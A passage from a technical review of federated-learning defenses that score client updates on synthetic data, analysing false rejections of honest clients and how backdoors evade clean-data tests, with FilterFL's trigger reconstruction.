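The order can also fail to hold at all. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) ranked 24 models on each of 12 synthetic face datasets and seven real benchmarks. The models decide whether two photographs show the same person. For five of the synthetic datasets, the table gives the average Spearman coefficient with the real benchmarks and the range of FIDs.

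| Synthetic dataset | Spearman coefficient | FID |
|---|---|---|
| MorphFace | 0.87 | 32–64 |
| Vec2Face | 0.87 | 52–92 |
| CemiFace | 0.65 | 26–58 |
| SynMulti-PIE | 0.03 | 122–182 |
| ControlFace10k | −0.52 | 230–352 |

MorphFace and Vec2Face agreed with the real benchmarks about as well as the real benchmarks agreed with one another. ControlFace10k tended to reverse the order, although its creators designed it for evaluation. A very high FID was a warning sign, but low values didn't identify the best datasets, since CemiFace's were lower than MorphFace's. Borsukiewicz and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to variety. Pictures of one person must vary enough to challenge the models, while different people must remain distinguishable.

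Their results also show that synthetic data can correlate strongly with real benchmarks and still rank models poorly. For one common error rate, CemiFace had a linear correlation of 0.97 with the real benchmarks but a Spearman coefficient of 0.65. A few very weak models can produce a strong linear correlation even if the others are in the wrong order.

This is a reason for caution about an otherwise encouraging result in Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk's *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026). They used four recent generators to recreate photographs of big cats and bears, trained 90 network designs on the generated images, and tested them on both real and generated images. The error rates on real and generated images were strongly linearly related, with an $r^2$ of up to 0.92.

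Odunlami and colleagues also trained a classifier on generated images with correct labels and real images with wrong labels. Its error rate was about 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. Ordinary training would almost never produce such a model, but it shows that a high score on generated images does not by itself guarantee a high score on real ones.

The underlying problem is that the generated data may not cover all the real data. If a share $s$ of real examples lies in regions where the generator produces nothing, the test doesn't measure a model's accuracy there, and a model that is perfect everywhere else could have a real accuracy as low as $1-s$. Odunlami and colleagues prove that a guarantee is possible if the real images are close enough to generated ones and neither the model's output nor the true label probabilities change too abruptly between nearby images. A server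 could hardly verify these conditions.

None of these ranking experiments included poisoned models, and most compared different network designs. Clients in federated learning usually train the same design from the same starting point, so their models may differ much less. *Synthetic Data as Validation* (2023) comes closer to this situation. It chooses among saved versions of a model during training by testing them on scans of healthy people with synthetic tumors added. The chosen versions tended to work well on new data, including data from other sources. Ranking a badly damaged model last should be easier than choosing between good versions, but the ranking may not reveal an attack that does only slight damage.

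### Equal quotas, unequal quality

A conditional generator can produce 100 images per class and still represent some classes badly. In Ravuri and Vinyals's experiments, BigGAN-deep generated as many images of each class as the real dataset contained, but a classifier trained on the generated images recognized none of the real balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas.

One cause is repetition. If a model's true accuracy on a class is 80%, measuring it on 100 independent images gives a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the 100 images are 20 near-copies of each of five pictures, the standard error is about 18 points, because the server has in effect tested the model on only five pictures.

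Labels can also be wrong in only one class. HunyuanImage sometimes produced bulls when Khan and colleagues asked for bullfrogs, and they corrected this by adding scientific names to the prompts. In *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026), a strong classifier recognized 98.8% of real melanomas but only 83.3% of 1,000 generated ones. Its predictions alone can't show whether the other 16.7% look benign or are plausible melanomas of a kind that it classifies poorly.

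Suppose a test set has ten classes with 100 images each, but 20 of the images labeled "cat" show dogs. An unpoisoned model classifies 90% of each class correctly and mistakes 5% of dogs for cats. A poisoned model is equally accurate on every class except dogs, where it classifies 90% as cats and only 5% correctly.

| Correct answers according to the test | Honest model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
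| 100 images labeled "cat" | 73 | 90 |
| 100 images labeled "dog" | 90 | 5 |
| 800 images of the other classes | 720 | 720 |
| Total with the wrong labels | 883 | 815 |
| Total if all labels were right | 900 | 815 |

The honest model gets 72 of the 80 real cats right and is also marked correct for the one dog that it mistakes for a cat. The poisoned model gets the same 72 cats right and gains 18 points from the mislabeled dogs. The wrong labels lower the honest model's overall accuracy by only 1.7 points, which shrinks its lead from 8.5 to 6.8 points. But on the "cat" class alone, the poisoned model looks much better. This could mislead a server that checks each class separately, or make an honest client whose data are mostly cats look malicious.

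### The mix of classes and subgroups

Equal quotas raise another problem, because the clients' data rarely contain equal numbers of every class. A model's overall accuracy is the weighted sum of its accuracies $a_c$ on the classes:

$$A=\sum_{c=1}^{C} w_c\,a_c$$

A uniform test set gives every class the weight $w_c=1/C$, while in the clients' combined data $w_c$ is the real share of class $c$, which the server doesn't know. The choice of weights can change which of two models ranks higher. For example, if 90% of the clients' scans show healthy patients and 10% show a disease, a uniform test set raises the weight of the disease class from 0.1 to 0.5.

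| Model | Accuracy on healthy | Accuracy on disease | Uniform mix | Clients' mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 50% | 74.5% | 94.1% |
| B | 90% | 80% | 85.0% | 89.0% |

Either class mix is reasonable. The clients' mix measures how often the model is right in practice, while the uniform mix prevents a model from scoring well despite performing poorly on a rare disease. The server can compare the two without new images by reweighting the same per-class accuracies. The choice affects which model scores higher only when neither is better on every class. In that case, the server could ask the clients for their class counts, but malicious clients can lie.

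The same formula applies within a class, with subgroups in place of classes. Khan and colleagues put subtypes into their prompts, so that "bird" included sparrows, pigeons, seagulls, ducks, parrots and eagles. Owls and penguins are not on the list, so they have a weight of zero in the test unless the generator produces them by mistake.

Prompts can make small subgroups easier to test. If a subgroup makes up 2% of a class, a server that samples at the natural rate needs 1,500 images of that class to get about 30 from the subgroup. With prompts, the server can request those 30 directly. But someone has to know that the subgroup exists, and the generator has to portray it correctly.

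### Checks with few or no real examples

The simplest check is to look at the images. If 5% of the images in a class are wrong, a random sample of 60 of them will contain at least one error about 95% of the time. This assumes that the person checking can recognize the class, which is reasonable for frogs but not for melanomas. Looking at the images also reveals repetition, but not which real cases are missing.

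A statistical test for repetition uses the birthday paradox, the fact that 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday. Ravuri and Vinyals cite a version for GANs, in which a person looks for near-duplicates in random batches of images. If about half of all batches of 24 contain a near-duplicate, the generator behaves as if it could produce only about 400 different images. This estimate assumes that all these images are equally likely, so it will be too low if the generator produces a few images often and many others rarely.

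A pretrained classifier can check labels automatically, as CLIP does in FedDoG, if it can recognize the classes and doesn't make the same mistakes as the generator. Because such checks accept easy images more often, the server should also inspect some of the rejected images.

The server can also rank the clients' models on images from several generators. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) similarly recommends that people who have only synthetic data test a model on the output of generators other than the one that supplied its training data. If the server's rankings disagree, at least one test set is unreliable. Agreement is reassuring only if the generators have different flaws, and they may not. Khan and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish real images from the output of three generators. The classifiers also recognized 58% to 92% of images from a fourth generator not used in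 training, so the generators must share some artifacts.

If the server has some real images, it can train a similar classifier to test its own generator. An accuracy near 50% suggests that the real and generated distributions match, though *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (2026) stresses that this isn't proof. Generated images can still be useful when the classifier's accuracy is high. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, such classifiers were at least 97% accurate on the generators they had trained on, yet images from those generators gave an almost correct ranking of the 17 CIFAR-10 models.

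The most relevant check is whether the generated images rank models correctly. If public models with published accuracies exist for the task, the server can test them on the generated images and compare the resulting ranking with the published one. For face recognition, Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest aiming for a Spearman coefficient above 0.9 and for rankings that differ no more than those from different real benchmarks. This check requires no real images, but it assumes that the published accuracies also hold for the clients' data.

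If no public models exist, the server can add increasing amounts of noise to copies of the global model and check that their scores fall. A fall would show that the test detects this kind of damage, but it could still miss a more selective attack.

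## Why honest clients can look malicious

A server that tests updates on generated data can reject honest clients even when that data ranks ordinary classifiers in nearly the right order. This can happen when flaws in the data lower some clients' scores more than others'. The generator does not cause every false rejection, because an honest client with unusual data can also fail a test on perfect real images.

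### When a distribution gap changes a decision

Let $r_i$ be the accuracy of client $i$'s model on the real data that the server would use if it had them, and $s_i$ its accuracy on the generated data. The client's bias is the difference:

$$b_i=s_i-r_i$$

An honest client $i$ scores higher than a malicious client $j$ if $s_i>s_j$, which is the same as

$$r_i-r_j>b_j-b_i$$

In other words, the honest client's real lead has to be larger than the advantage that the generated data give the malicious client.

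For example, the real accuracies might be 0.90 for an honest client and 0.70 for a malicious one. If the generated images lower both by 0.15, the scores are 0.75 and 0.55. A mean, median or clustering rule makes the same decision, because its cutoff also falls by 0.15, but a fixed threshold of 0.80 now rejects both clients. If the honest client instead loses 0.30 and the malicious one only 0.05, the scores are 0.60 and 0.65, so the malicious client ranks higher.

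A general guarantee uses the total variation distance between the real distribution $P$ and the generated distribution $Q$ of labeled examples. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event $A$:

$$\text{TV}=\max_A|P(A)-Q(A)|$$

A model's accuracy is the probability of a correct prediction, so each client's bias, its accuracy on synthetic data minus its accuracy on real data, lies between −TV and +TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two data distributions. A client whose real accuracy is more than 2 TV above another's therefore also scores higher on the synthetic data.

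If TV is 0.05, the honest client needs a lead of 10 percentage points. For images, the guarantee is almost useless. If a classifier can separate equal numbers of real and generated images with 97% accuracy, as Khan and colleagues' classifiers could for some generators, TV is at least 2 × 0.97 − 1 = 0.94, and the honest client would need an impossible lead of 188 points. Yet images from those generators could still be used to rank classifiers well. The bound covers the worst case, but most differences between real and generated images have little effect on which label a model chooses.

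### A specialist and an attacker

Consider an honest client that holds only two of ten classes. After local training, its model is 95% accurate on those two and 60% accurate on the other eight. On a balanced test it scores

$$\frac{2\times0.95+8\times0.60}{10}=0.67$$

A malicious client relabels all its dog images as cats. Its model is 90% accurate on the other nine classes and always wrong on dogs, so its overall accuracy is 81%. That is 14 points higher than the honest client's accuracy, even if every test image is real and correctly labeled.

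Clients with data from only two classes are a standard test case. *FL-CLEANER* (2025), for example, evaluates a defense on them and traces the setup to the paper that introduced federated averaging.

If eight ordinary honest clients join them, each scoring 0.88, the mean is 0.85 and the median is 0.88, so the mean and median rules both reject the specialist along with the attacker. A fixed threshold of 0.80 accepts the attacker and rejects only the specialist. Two-cluster splitting does the same, because the attacker's 0.81 is closer to 0.88 than to the specialist's 0.67.

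Imperfect images can make this worse. The specialist's model already has low confidence on its eight weak classes, so poor textures might lower its accuracy on those classes from 0.60 to 0.45, while lowering the attacker's accuracy on its nine good classes only from 0.90 to 0.85. The specialist's bias is then −0.12 and the attacker's is −0.045, so the attacker's lead grows from 14 points to 21.5.

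The gap can also reverse a correct ranking. Suppose an honest client whose data covers five classes is 95% accurate on those and 75% accurate on the rest. It scores 0.85 on real images, 4 points above the attacker. A bias of −0.12 lowers its score to 0.73, below the attacker's 0.765.

### Rejections in rounds without attackers

A server that uses the mean score as its threshold always rejects at least one client, because clients can't all score above their own average. The number rejected depends on how the scores are spread. If nine clients score 0.90 and a tenth scores 0.80, the server rejects one. If the scores are spread evenly around the mean, it rejects half. In Zafar and colleagues' algorithm for GAN-Filter, a model must score strictly above the mean, so the server would reject every client if all the scores were identical.

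In Zafar and colleagues' tests of GAN-Filter with no attackers and nearly identical data at every client, the mean rule accepted 79% of honest clients' updates on MNIST, 74% on Fashion-MNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10. Clustering did slightly better, at 85%, 78% and 68%. Rejecting the other updates did not reduce accuracy, because the accepted clients had the same kinds of data. With very uneven data, the mean rule's accuracy stayed within two percentage points of plain averaging on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on Fashion-MNIST accuracy fell to the level of random guessing.

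The percentile rule that Alharbi and colleagues use in SD-CSFL also rejects a fixed share $\delta$ of clients, half from each end of the score range. The server recomputes the cutoffs every round from the clients' own scores. With 30 clients and $\delta=0.2$, it rejects the three clients with the lowest scores and the three with the highest, whether the round has 18 attackers or none.

Random rejections mostly slow training down. If a client fails by chance in 40% of rounds, the model still learns from its data in the other 60%. But a client with specialized data can score low because of that data and fail every round, in which case the model never learns from it.

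### FLTrust with a biased root dataset

In direction scoring, a distribution gap changes the direction of the reference update. Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing a growing share of FLTrust's 100 root examples, all real and correctly labeled, from a single class. With ten classes, a share of 0.4 means 40 examples of that class and about seven of each other class, while a share of 0.8 leaves only about two of each other class.

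The table shows the global model's error rate. In the attack rows, 20% of clients used an attack designed against FLTrust. The activity data come from the phones of 30 real people, and the task is to recognize six activities, such as walking or sitting.

| Data | Attack | Balanced | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, uneven | None | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| MNIST, uneven | Adaptive | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
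| Fashion-MNIST | None | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adaptive | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Phone activity | None | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Phone activity | Adaptive | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

With only honest clients, FLTrust lost little accuracy up to a share of 0.6, but at 0.8 it failed completely on CIFAR-10. Under attack, it broke down at smaller shares.

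Cao and colleagues report errors rather than trust scores, so the table doesn't show how many honest clients got zero weight. A likely explanation is that a reference update trained almost entirely on one class mainly pushes the model to predict that class, and honest updates from clients with other classes point the opposite way. A conditional generator can avoid this failure by producing equal numbers of each class. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the classes are balanced but the images look wrong.

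FLTrust was also sensitive to its root data in later tests. In the *XFED* test on shopping records, which have 100 classes, accuracy without an attack fell gradually as one class's share of the root data grew, from 73.9% at a share of 0.1 to 68.5% at 0.5 and 60.2% at 0.9. The accuracy lost to an attack rose from 8.8 to 17.1 points. Even the root data with a share of 0.1 was skewed, since a balanced share would be 0.01.

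Xiao and colleagues removed three classes from the root dataset and left the clients' data unchanged. The accuracy of their defense, BR-DRAG, fell but stayed above that of FLTrust with a complete root dataset. Their text and figure caption are inconsistent about whether the data were CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, so they removed either 30% or 3% of the classes.

BR-DRAG differs from FLTrust in how it handles updates that disagree with the reference. FLTrust gives an update no weight if its cosine with the reference is negative, which Xiao and colleagues say also excludes honest clients with very biased data. BR-DRAG instead mixes every rescaled update $g$ with the reference $r$:

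$$v=(1-h)\,\frac{\|r\|}{\|g\|}\,g+h\,r,\qquad h=c\,(1-x)$$

Here $x$ is the cosine and $c$ is a setting. With $c=0.5$, an update with a cosine of −0.6 gets $h=0.8$, so it keeps a fifth of its weight. With $c=1$, $h$ is 1.6 and the update gets a weight of −0.6, which reverses it. This helps if an attacker flipped the update's sign, but if the client is honest, it pushes the model away from what the client learned.

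*FoggyTrust* (Rassou, 2026) calculates trust separately for each group of similar clients, and reports an improvement of more than 50% over FLTrust on CIFAR-10 under two attacks. A server could similarly generate one test set for children's hospitals and another for general hospitals. This would require knowing which clients belong together, and attackers concentrated in a small group could outnumber its honest members.

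*VARS-FL* (2026) found that a small validation set was enough to select which industrial devices take part in training. The set was class-balanced, had a few thousand examples, and was collected independently of the devices. But that is far more than FLTrust's 100 examples, and choosing useful devices is easier than identifying malicious ones.

### Scoring each class separately

A single score hides the difference between a client that is mediocre on eight classes and one that is always wrong on one. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, therefore score each client on every class and use the total as its weight in the average:

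$$S_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\max\!\left(1,\Big(\frac{\bar L_k}{\bar L}\Big)^{s_2}\right)\frac{s_1(\bar L_k-L_{k,i})}{D_k}+C\,s_1\right]$$

Here $L_{k,i}$ is client $i$'s loss on class $k$, $\bar L_k$ is the clients' average loss on that class, $\bar L$ is the average over all classes, and $D_k$ is the mean absolute deviation of the clients' losses from $\bar L_k$. A client gains points on a class if its loss is below average. The factor with $s_2$ multiplies these points on classes where the clients do badly as a group. With FedVal's settings of $s_1=3$ and $C=3$, an average client gets 9 points per class.

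Four of five honest clients might have a loss of 0.2 on a common class and 2.0 on a rare one, while the fifth specializes in the rare class and has losses of 2.2 and 0.5. The specialist's average loss is the highest, 1.35 against 1.10, so a server that removes the client with the highest average loss would remove it. With $s_2=3$, FedVal gives the specialist 34.7 points and each of the others 13.8, so the specialist gets 39% of the total weight. FedVal's experiments also include a term for overall loss, which would reduce this to 23%, slightly more than the 20% equal share.

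Valadi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with two classes missing from 70% of the clients. Accuracy on those classes stayed near zero for most methods, while FedVal learned them. On FEMNIST, accuracy on lowercase letters, the rarest characters, rose from 32% with plain averaging to 53%. On income data, the model went from recognizing 19% of high earners in underrepresented groups to recognizing 50%, after they added this measure to the score. Ten validation examples per class were enough to resist the attacks they tried on CIFAR-10.

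Attackers can exploit the same bonus by doing well on a neglected class and using the influence they gain to harm other classes. If the fifth client in the example were malicious and had damaged the common class on purpose, its losses and weight would be the same.

If the generator produces poor images of one class, all honest clients have a high loss on that class, and FedVal gives it extra weight. The server then favors the clients whose updates best fit its least reliable images.

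Valadi and colleagues warn that colluding clients could shift the averages, but consider this mostly irrelevant for classification because the loss is limited. However, cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has no upper limit unless the server sets one. The formula also penalizes identical attackers less as their share of a round grows. If their share is $m$, their loss is $1/(2m)$ mean deviations above the average. Without the bonus for difficult classes, they lose all their weight only if $m$ is at most one sixth. At 40%, each attacker would keep 5.25 points per class, against 11.5 for an honest client. Yet FedVal converged with 80% malicious clients, probably because the server tries several values of $s_2$ each round and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss. A large $s_2$ can push the attackers' scores below zero.

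### Comparing with earlier models and real examples

The server could also measure how much each client's update changes the previous global model's accuracy on the generated data. Any flaw in the data that affects the old and new models equally cancels out, and the server can accept everyone in a round without attackers. If the previous model in the specialist example was 85% accurate on every class, the specialist lowers overall accuracy by 18 points and the attacker by only 4. The largest drop on any one class separates them better, since it is 25 points for the specialist and 85 for the attacker.

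A limit of 50 points per class would therefore accept the specialist and reject the attacker. But the attacker could relabel only some of its dog examples and stay just under the limit. Long local training might also make an honest specialist forget some classes almost completely.

A stricter limit on overall accuracy would also flag normal variation. *STAIN-FL* (2026) reports that accuracy moves by 2–3% per round in honest training on uneven data, and argues that defenders can hardly distinguish drops below 5% from noise. Attackers who lower accuracy by 2 points a round could lower it by 20 points in ten rounds, unless honest clients make up the loss. The server would have to keep an older model as a second reference to detect this gradual decline.

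*FedGraM* (2025) lists a test called RONI, which compares the combined model with and without a client's update. This test is less likely to wrongly flag honest clients with specialized data, because other clients can make up for their weak classes. However, one client among 100 barely changes the combined model, and a test on 100 images can't detect an accuracy change smaller than one percentage point.

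With a few real examples, the server could try to estimate the biases and subtract them. The average bias is fairly easy to estimate, but it only matters for fixed thresholds. Differences in bias between clients are harder to estimate. An accuracy of 0.67 measured on 100 real images has a standard error of 4.7 points, while the difference in bias between the specialist and the attacker was 7.5 points. If the two models' errors were independent, the server would need about 270 real images for this difference to be twice its standard error, and with that many it could test the clients on real images directly.

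The closest experiment to adding a few real images replaced all the synthetic ones. Alharbi and colleagues ran SD-CSFL once with synthetic images and once with real CIFAR-10 images that the clients had not used, and the synthetic version did slightly worse. This suggests that a closer match to the clients' data helps, but it doesn't show that a few real images would be enough. If the server asks clients for real images, malicious clients can send wrong ones.

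### Soft weights and longer records

The server can weight each update by its score instead of accepting or rejecting it. In the round with eight ordinary clients, weights proportional to accuracy would give the specialist 7.9% of the total and the attacker 9.5%, compared with 10% each in a plain average. Both would keep most of their influence.

FLTrust also uses soft weights, and Cao and colleagues tested it without its stricter parts. On uneven MNIST, allowing negative trust scores raised the error rate from 0.05 to 0.28 without an attack, and to at least 0.90 under every attack. When the server no longer rescaled updates, an attack that multiplies malicious updates by a large factor raised the error rate to 0.94. Soft weights therefore need a limit on update length, and FLTrust still has to exclude updates that point the wrong way.

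Judging clients over several rounds reduces errors caused by chance, but not those caused by a client's unusual data. Suppose the server bans a client that fails at least 14 of 20 tests. An honest client that fails 40% of the time by chance has a 0.6% risk of being banned. An honest client that fails 90% of the time because its data are specialized has a 99.8% risk. ClipFL also kept a long record of each client, but it still removed clients with correct labels when the data were uneven.

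Another approach, FLDetector, predicts each client's next model from its history. Dou and colleagues found that very uneven data greatly reduce FLDetector's accuracy, because honest clients' models become hard to predict. Attackers can also behave well until they have a good record, then start poisoning.

A server needs time to build a record of each client. In Zafar and colleagues' experiments, the server picks 10 of 100 clients in each of 200 rounds, so each client takes part about 20 times. In a system with millions of phones, most might take part only once.

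SD-CSFL lets rejected clients return if their scores become normal again. Until then, they don't receive the new global model, so an honest client continues from an old one and may look even more abnormal. Alharbi and colleagues offer a variant that sends rejected clients the new model with a little noise added. This keeps them closer to the other clients, but it gives attackers a nearly exact copy of the model, and the defense's accuracy fluctuated more.

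### Which clients lose influence

A good overall true negative rate can hide a group that the server almost always rejects. If a group makes up a share $p$ of honest clients, and the server accepts a share $a$ of its updates and a share $a'$ of the others, the group's share of the accepted updates is

$$p'=\frac{p\,a}{p\,a+(1-p)\,a'}$$

Suppose 10% of the hospitals in a network treat only children, and the server accepts 20% of their updates and 90% of the other hospitals' updates. The true negative rate is 0.83, which looks good, but the children's hospitals supply only 2.4% of the accepted updates. The global model then learns little about children, and a test set without children can't reveal the damage.

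Rejection doesn't always hurt rare groups. On FEMNIST, Valadi and colleagues found that most robust methods they tried treated the character classes more evenly than plain averaging did. In their test with missing classes, removing the clients with the highest loss also helped somewhat. The clients with the two rare classes also had all the others, so they did well on a balanced test, and the server tended to remove clients with missing classes.

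A balanced test thus favors clients with broad data. If a rare disease is spread across general hospitals, the test can protect the model's accuracy on it, but if most cases are at one specialist clinic, the test may remove the client the model needs. It may also remove a phone whose owner types in a minority language, or a factory with an unusual sensor. In simulations, researchers know who holds which data, so reporting true negative rates separately for such clients would expose the problem, but a real server usually lacks that information.

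## Backdoors and attackers who know the test

A backdoor changes a model's answers only on inputs that carry its trigger, and a server that doesn't know the trigger has no such inputs to test the model on. Even an imperfect test can detect label flipping and random noise, because they change the answers on ordinary inputs.

### Why clean tests miss a backdoor

Let $f$ be an honest model and $t$ the attacker's target label. An ideal backdoored model $f'$ behaves as follows:

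$$f'(x)=\begin{cases}t & \text{if } x \text{ carries the trigger}\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If no test input carries the trigger, the two models give the same answers and get the same score, overall and on every class. This holds whether the test images are real or generated, and however many there are. A trigger can appear in the test set only by chance, unless the generator has itself picked one up, a danger that Bi and Li raise. If one image in 1,000 happened to contain the trigger, the backdoor would lower the malicious client's score by about 0.1 percentage points, much less than the normal variation between honest clients.

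Real backdoors can work reliably while barely changing a model's overall accuracy. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Protect Federated Learning Against Backdoor Attacks via Data-Free Trigger Generation*, measured the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that the model gives the target label. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of clients malicious and no defense, the attack lowered the global model's accuracy from 85.5% to 84.9% and raised the attack success rate from 2.5% to 92.8%. On a dataset of German traffic signs, accuracy barely changed, but the model classified 99.6% of the triggered signs as a speed limit of 50.

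A network can learn both its normal task and a backdoor because it has spare capacity. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Flipping Weight Updates* (2024) builds on earlier findings that backdoors use particular neurons, which stay dormant on clean data. After training, the server runs the global model on clean auxiliary data, finds the least active input neurons and reverses their weight updates, stopping when accuracy on the auxiliary data drops too far. Generated data might work for this too, but if the data left out a rare group, the server could wrongly treat the neurons that recognize that group as dormant.

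Clean tests can still catch crude backdoors, because scaling up an update to plant a backdoor in a single round can damage the rest of the model. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, a single late attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 81.0%.

Direction scoring has the same weakness. Suppose a malicious update moves 4 units along FLTrust's reference update and 3 units at a right angle to it, and the 3-unit part plants the backdoor. The update's cosine with the reference is 4/5 = 0.8, so it gets more trust than an update from an honest client with unusual data and a cosine of 0.6. Rescaling the update shortens the part that plants the backdoor but doesn't remove it.

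Zafar and colleagues say they did not investigate backdoors and leave them to future work. An appendix lists backdoors among the four attacks they tested GAN-Filter against, but the fourth attack it describes is inner product manipulation, which is also the fourth attack in the results. GAN-Filter's results therefore don't apply to backdoors.

### What real trusted data can do

*When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026) tests how well clean reference data protect against backdoors in network intrusion detection, where a model classifies records of network traffic as harmless or as one of several kinds of attack. The attacker adds a fixed amount to the first few features of a record, and the backdoor makes the model classify that record as harmless. The server's trusted data were at least 1,024 records that no client held. These records were real, not synthetic, so the results concern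 clean reference data in general.

Their own defense, RepGuard, compares each client's model with a reference model that the server trains on the trusted records:

$$s_i=w_r\cos(\bar\phi_i,\bar\phi_0)+w_\ell\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_0)+w_a\,\text{acc}_i$$

Here $\bar\phi$ is the average internal features of each class, $z$ is the raw outputs, and $\text{acc}_i$ is the client's accuracy on the trusted records. The subscript 0 marks the reference model, and the weights add up to 1. Two of the ten clients were malicious. The server kept the six clients with the highest scores and mixed their updates with its own.

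The table shows attack success rates for a strong trigger of magnitude 5. The features were standardized, so this presumably means five standard deviations.

| Dataset | Plain averaging | FLTrust | RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.33 | about 1.0 | about 1.0 |
| NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 | 0.999 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, neither defense noticeably reduced the backdoor's success, but both improved ordinary classification, raising the average F1 score across classes from 0.30 with plain averaging to 0.63 with FLTrust and 0.68 with RepGuard. The malicious clients also flipped the signs of their updates, and the trusted data evidently helped against that.

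Tusar and Sazid attribute the low rate for plain averaging on NF-ToN-IoT to a weak classifier, not to resistance to the trigger. The defenses did lower attack success on NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, but this result is also hard to interpret. About 96% of that dataset is harmless traffic, and the undefended model's accuracy averaged only 0.15 over the ten classes. The model may have classified many attacks as harmless even without the trigger. If so, part of the improvement comes from better classification.

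Weaker triggers were easier to resist. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, at a trigger magnitude of 0.5, attack success was 0.40 with plain averaging, 0.23 with FLTrust and 0.10 with RepGuard. At magnitudes of 2 and above, it was close to 1 for all three. Clean reference data may force attackers to use larger triggers, which are easier to notice in the traffic.

Knowing the trigger helped much more. In one variant, the server added the attacker's exact trigger to its trusted records and penalized clients whose models classified those records as harmless. At a magnitude of 1, this cut attack success against RepGuard from 0.49 to 0.12 with almost no change in classification quality. A server could add a known trigger to generated images just as easily, but it would have to find out what the trigger is.

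### FilterFL generates the trigger

*FilterFL* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses generators to reconstruct the trigger. The details and figures below come from a 2023 paper by Yang and colleagues, which describes an earlier version of the defense. The defense relies on the observation that models learn a trigger faster than they learn ordinary classes. A round with poisoned updates should therefore leave a clear trace in the difference between the old global model and the new one.

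The server first averages all the client updates into a trial model. It then trains a conditional generator to make one image $x_c$ for each class $c$ that the old model can't classify but the trial model assigns to $c$. The generator minimizes

$$\sum_c\Big[\gamma\,\text{std}\big(p_{\text{old}}(x_c)\big)+(1-\gamma)\big(1-p_{\text{new}}(c\mid x_c)\big)\Big]$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the two models' class probabilities. The standard deviation is zero when the old model gives every class the same probability. Take $\gamma=0.5$ and ten classes. An ordinary 2 that both models recognize with certainty has a standard deviation of 0.3 and contributes 0.15 to the loss. A pattern that leaves the old model undecided but gets a probability of 0.9 from the trial model contributes only 0.05, so the generator favors the new pattern.

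Honest clients also teach the model new things, so the server needs a second step to separate triggers from ordinary features. A second generator makes a pattern $t_c$ for each class. The server adds this pattern to the first-stage images of the other classes and subtracts it from the image of class $c$. The loss for each class is

$$\gamma\,\text{std}(p_{\text{old}})+\lambda\big(1-p_{\text{new}}(c\mid x_k+t_c)\big)+(1-\gamma-\lambda)\,p_{\text{new}}(c\mid x_c-t_c)$$

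with the first term averaged over all the altered images and the second over the other classes $k$. A good pattern makes the trial model assign any image to class $c$, and removing it from $x_c$ makes the model stop doing so. A trigger has this effect, whereas adding the strokes of a 2 to a picture of a 9 usually doesn't produce a clear 2.

Finally, the server runs each client's model on the patterns. If a model assigns a pattern to its class with confidence above 0.5, the server excludes that model and averages the rest. This is the reverse of accuracy scoring, where confidently giving the requested label counts in a client's favor.

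The table's columns give accuracy and attack success on CIFAR-10 for two values of the Dirichlet parameter, with 10% of clients malicious.

| Defense | Accuracy, 0.5 | Attack success, 0.5 | Accuracy, 0.1 | Attack success, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.5% | 2.5% | 74.2% | 6.5% |
| Plain averaging | 84.9% | 92.8% | 77.1% | 97.0% |
| Median | 84.1% | 61.3% | 64.4% | 98.6% |
| Krum | 70.7% | 7.2% | 39.1% | 3.7% |
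| FilterFL (2023 version) | 85.5% | 2.5% | 72.6% | 7.4% |

On MNIST, attack success stayed below 1% even with 80% of clients malicious, though accuracy fell from 98.4% to 93.8%. Without the second step, attack success on the traffic signs rose from 0.5% to 89.7% at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1.

The results were sensitive to the confidence threshold. On CIFAR-10 with the most uneven data, raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 increased attack success from 7% to 46%, and lowering it to 0.3 reduced accuracy by ten points. Yang and colleagues chose 0.5 from these results, but a real server couldn't choose the threshold the same way because it can't measure attack success without the trigger.

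The method also assumes that the old global model is clean. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* describes how small errors in a defense accumulate over long training until the model has a backdoor. Once the old model responds to a trigger, the trigger is no longer new, and nothing pushes the first generator to produce it. The second step assumes that adding a pattern to an image is enough to activate the backdoor, so it might fail against a trigger that slightly bends the whole image.

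Zaid (2026), in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Federated Learning*, reduced FilterFL's server computation by about 80% by running the generators only in scheduled rounds and tracking each client's trustworthiness. Zaid also reports that the original FilterFL becomes weak with heterogeneous data and many attackers, and that the modified version cut attack success by up to about 97%. That weakness in the original conflicts with the near-complete protection in the 2023 experiments, so the defense may depend heavily on its settings or implementation.

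### When the attacker can copy the generator

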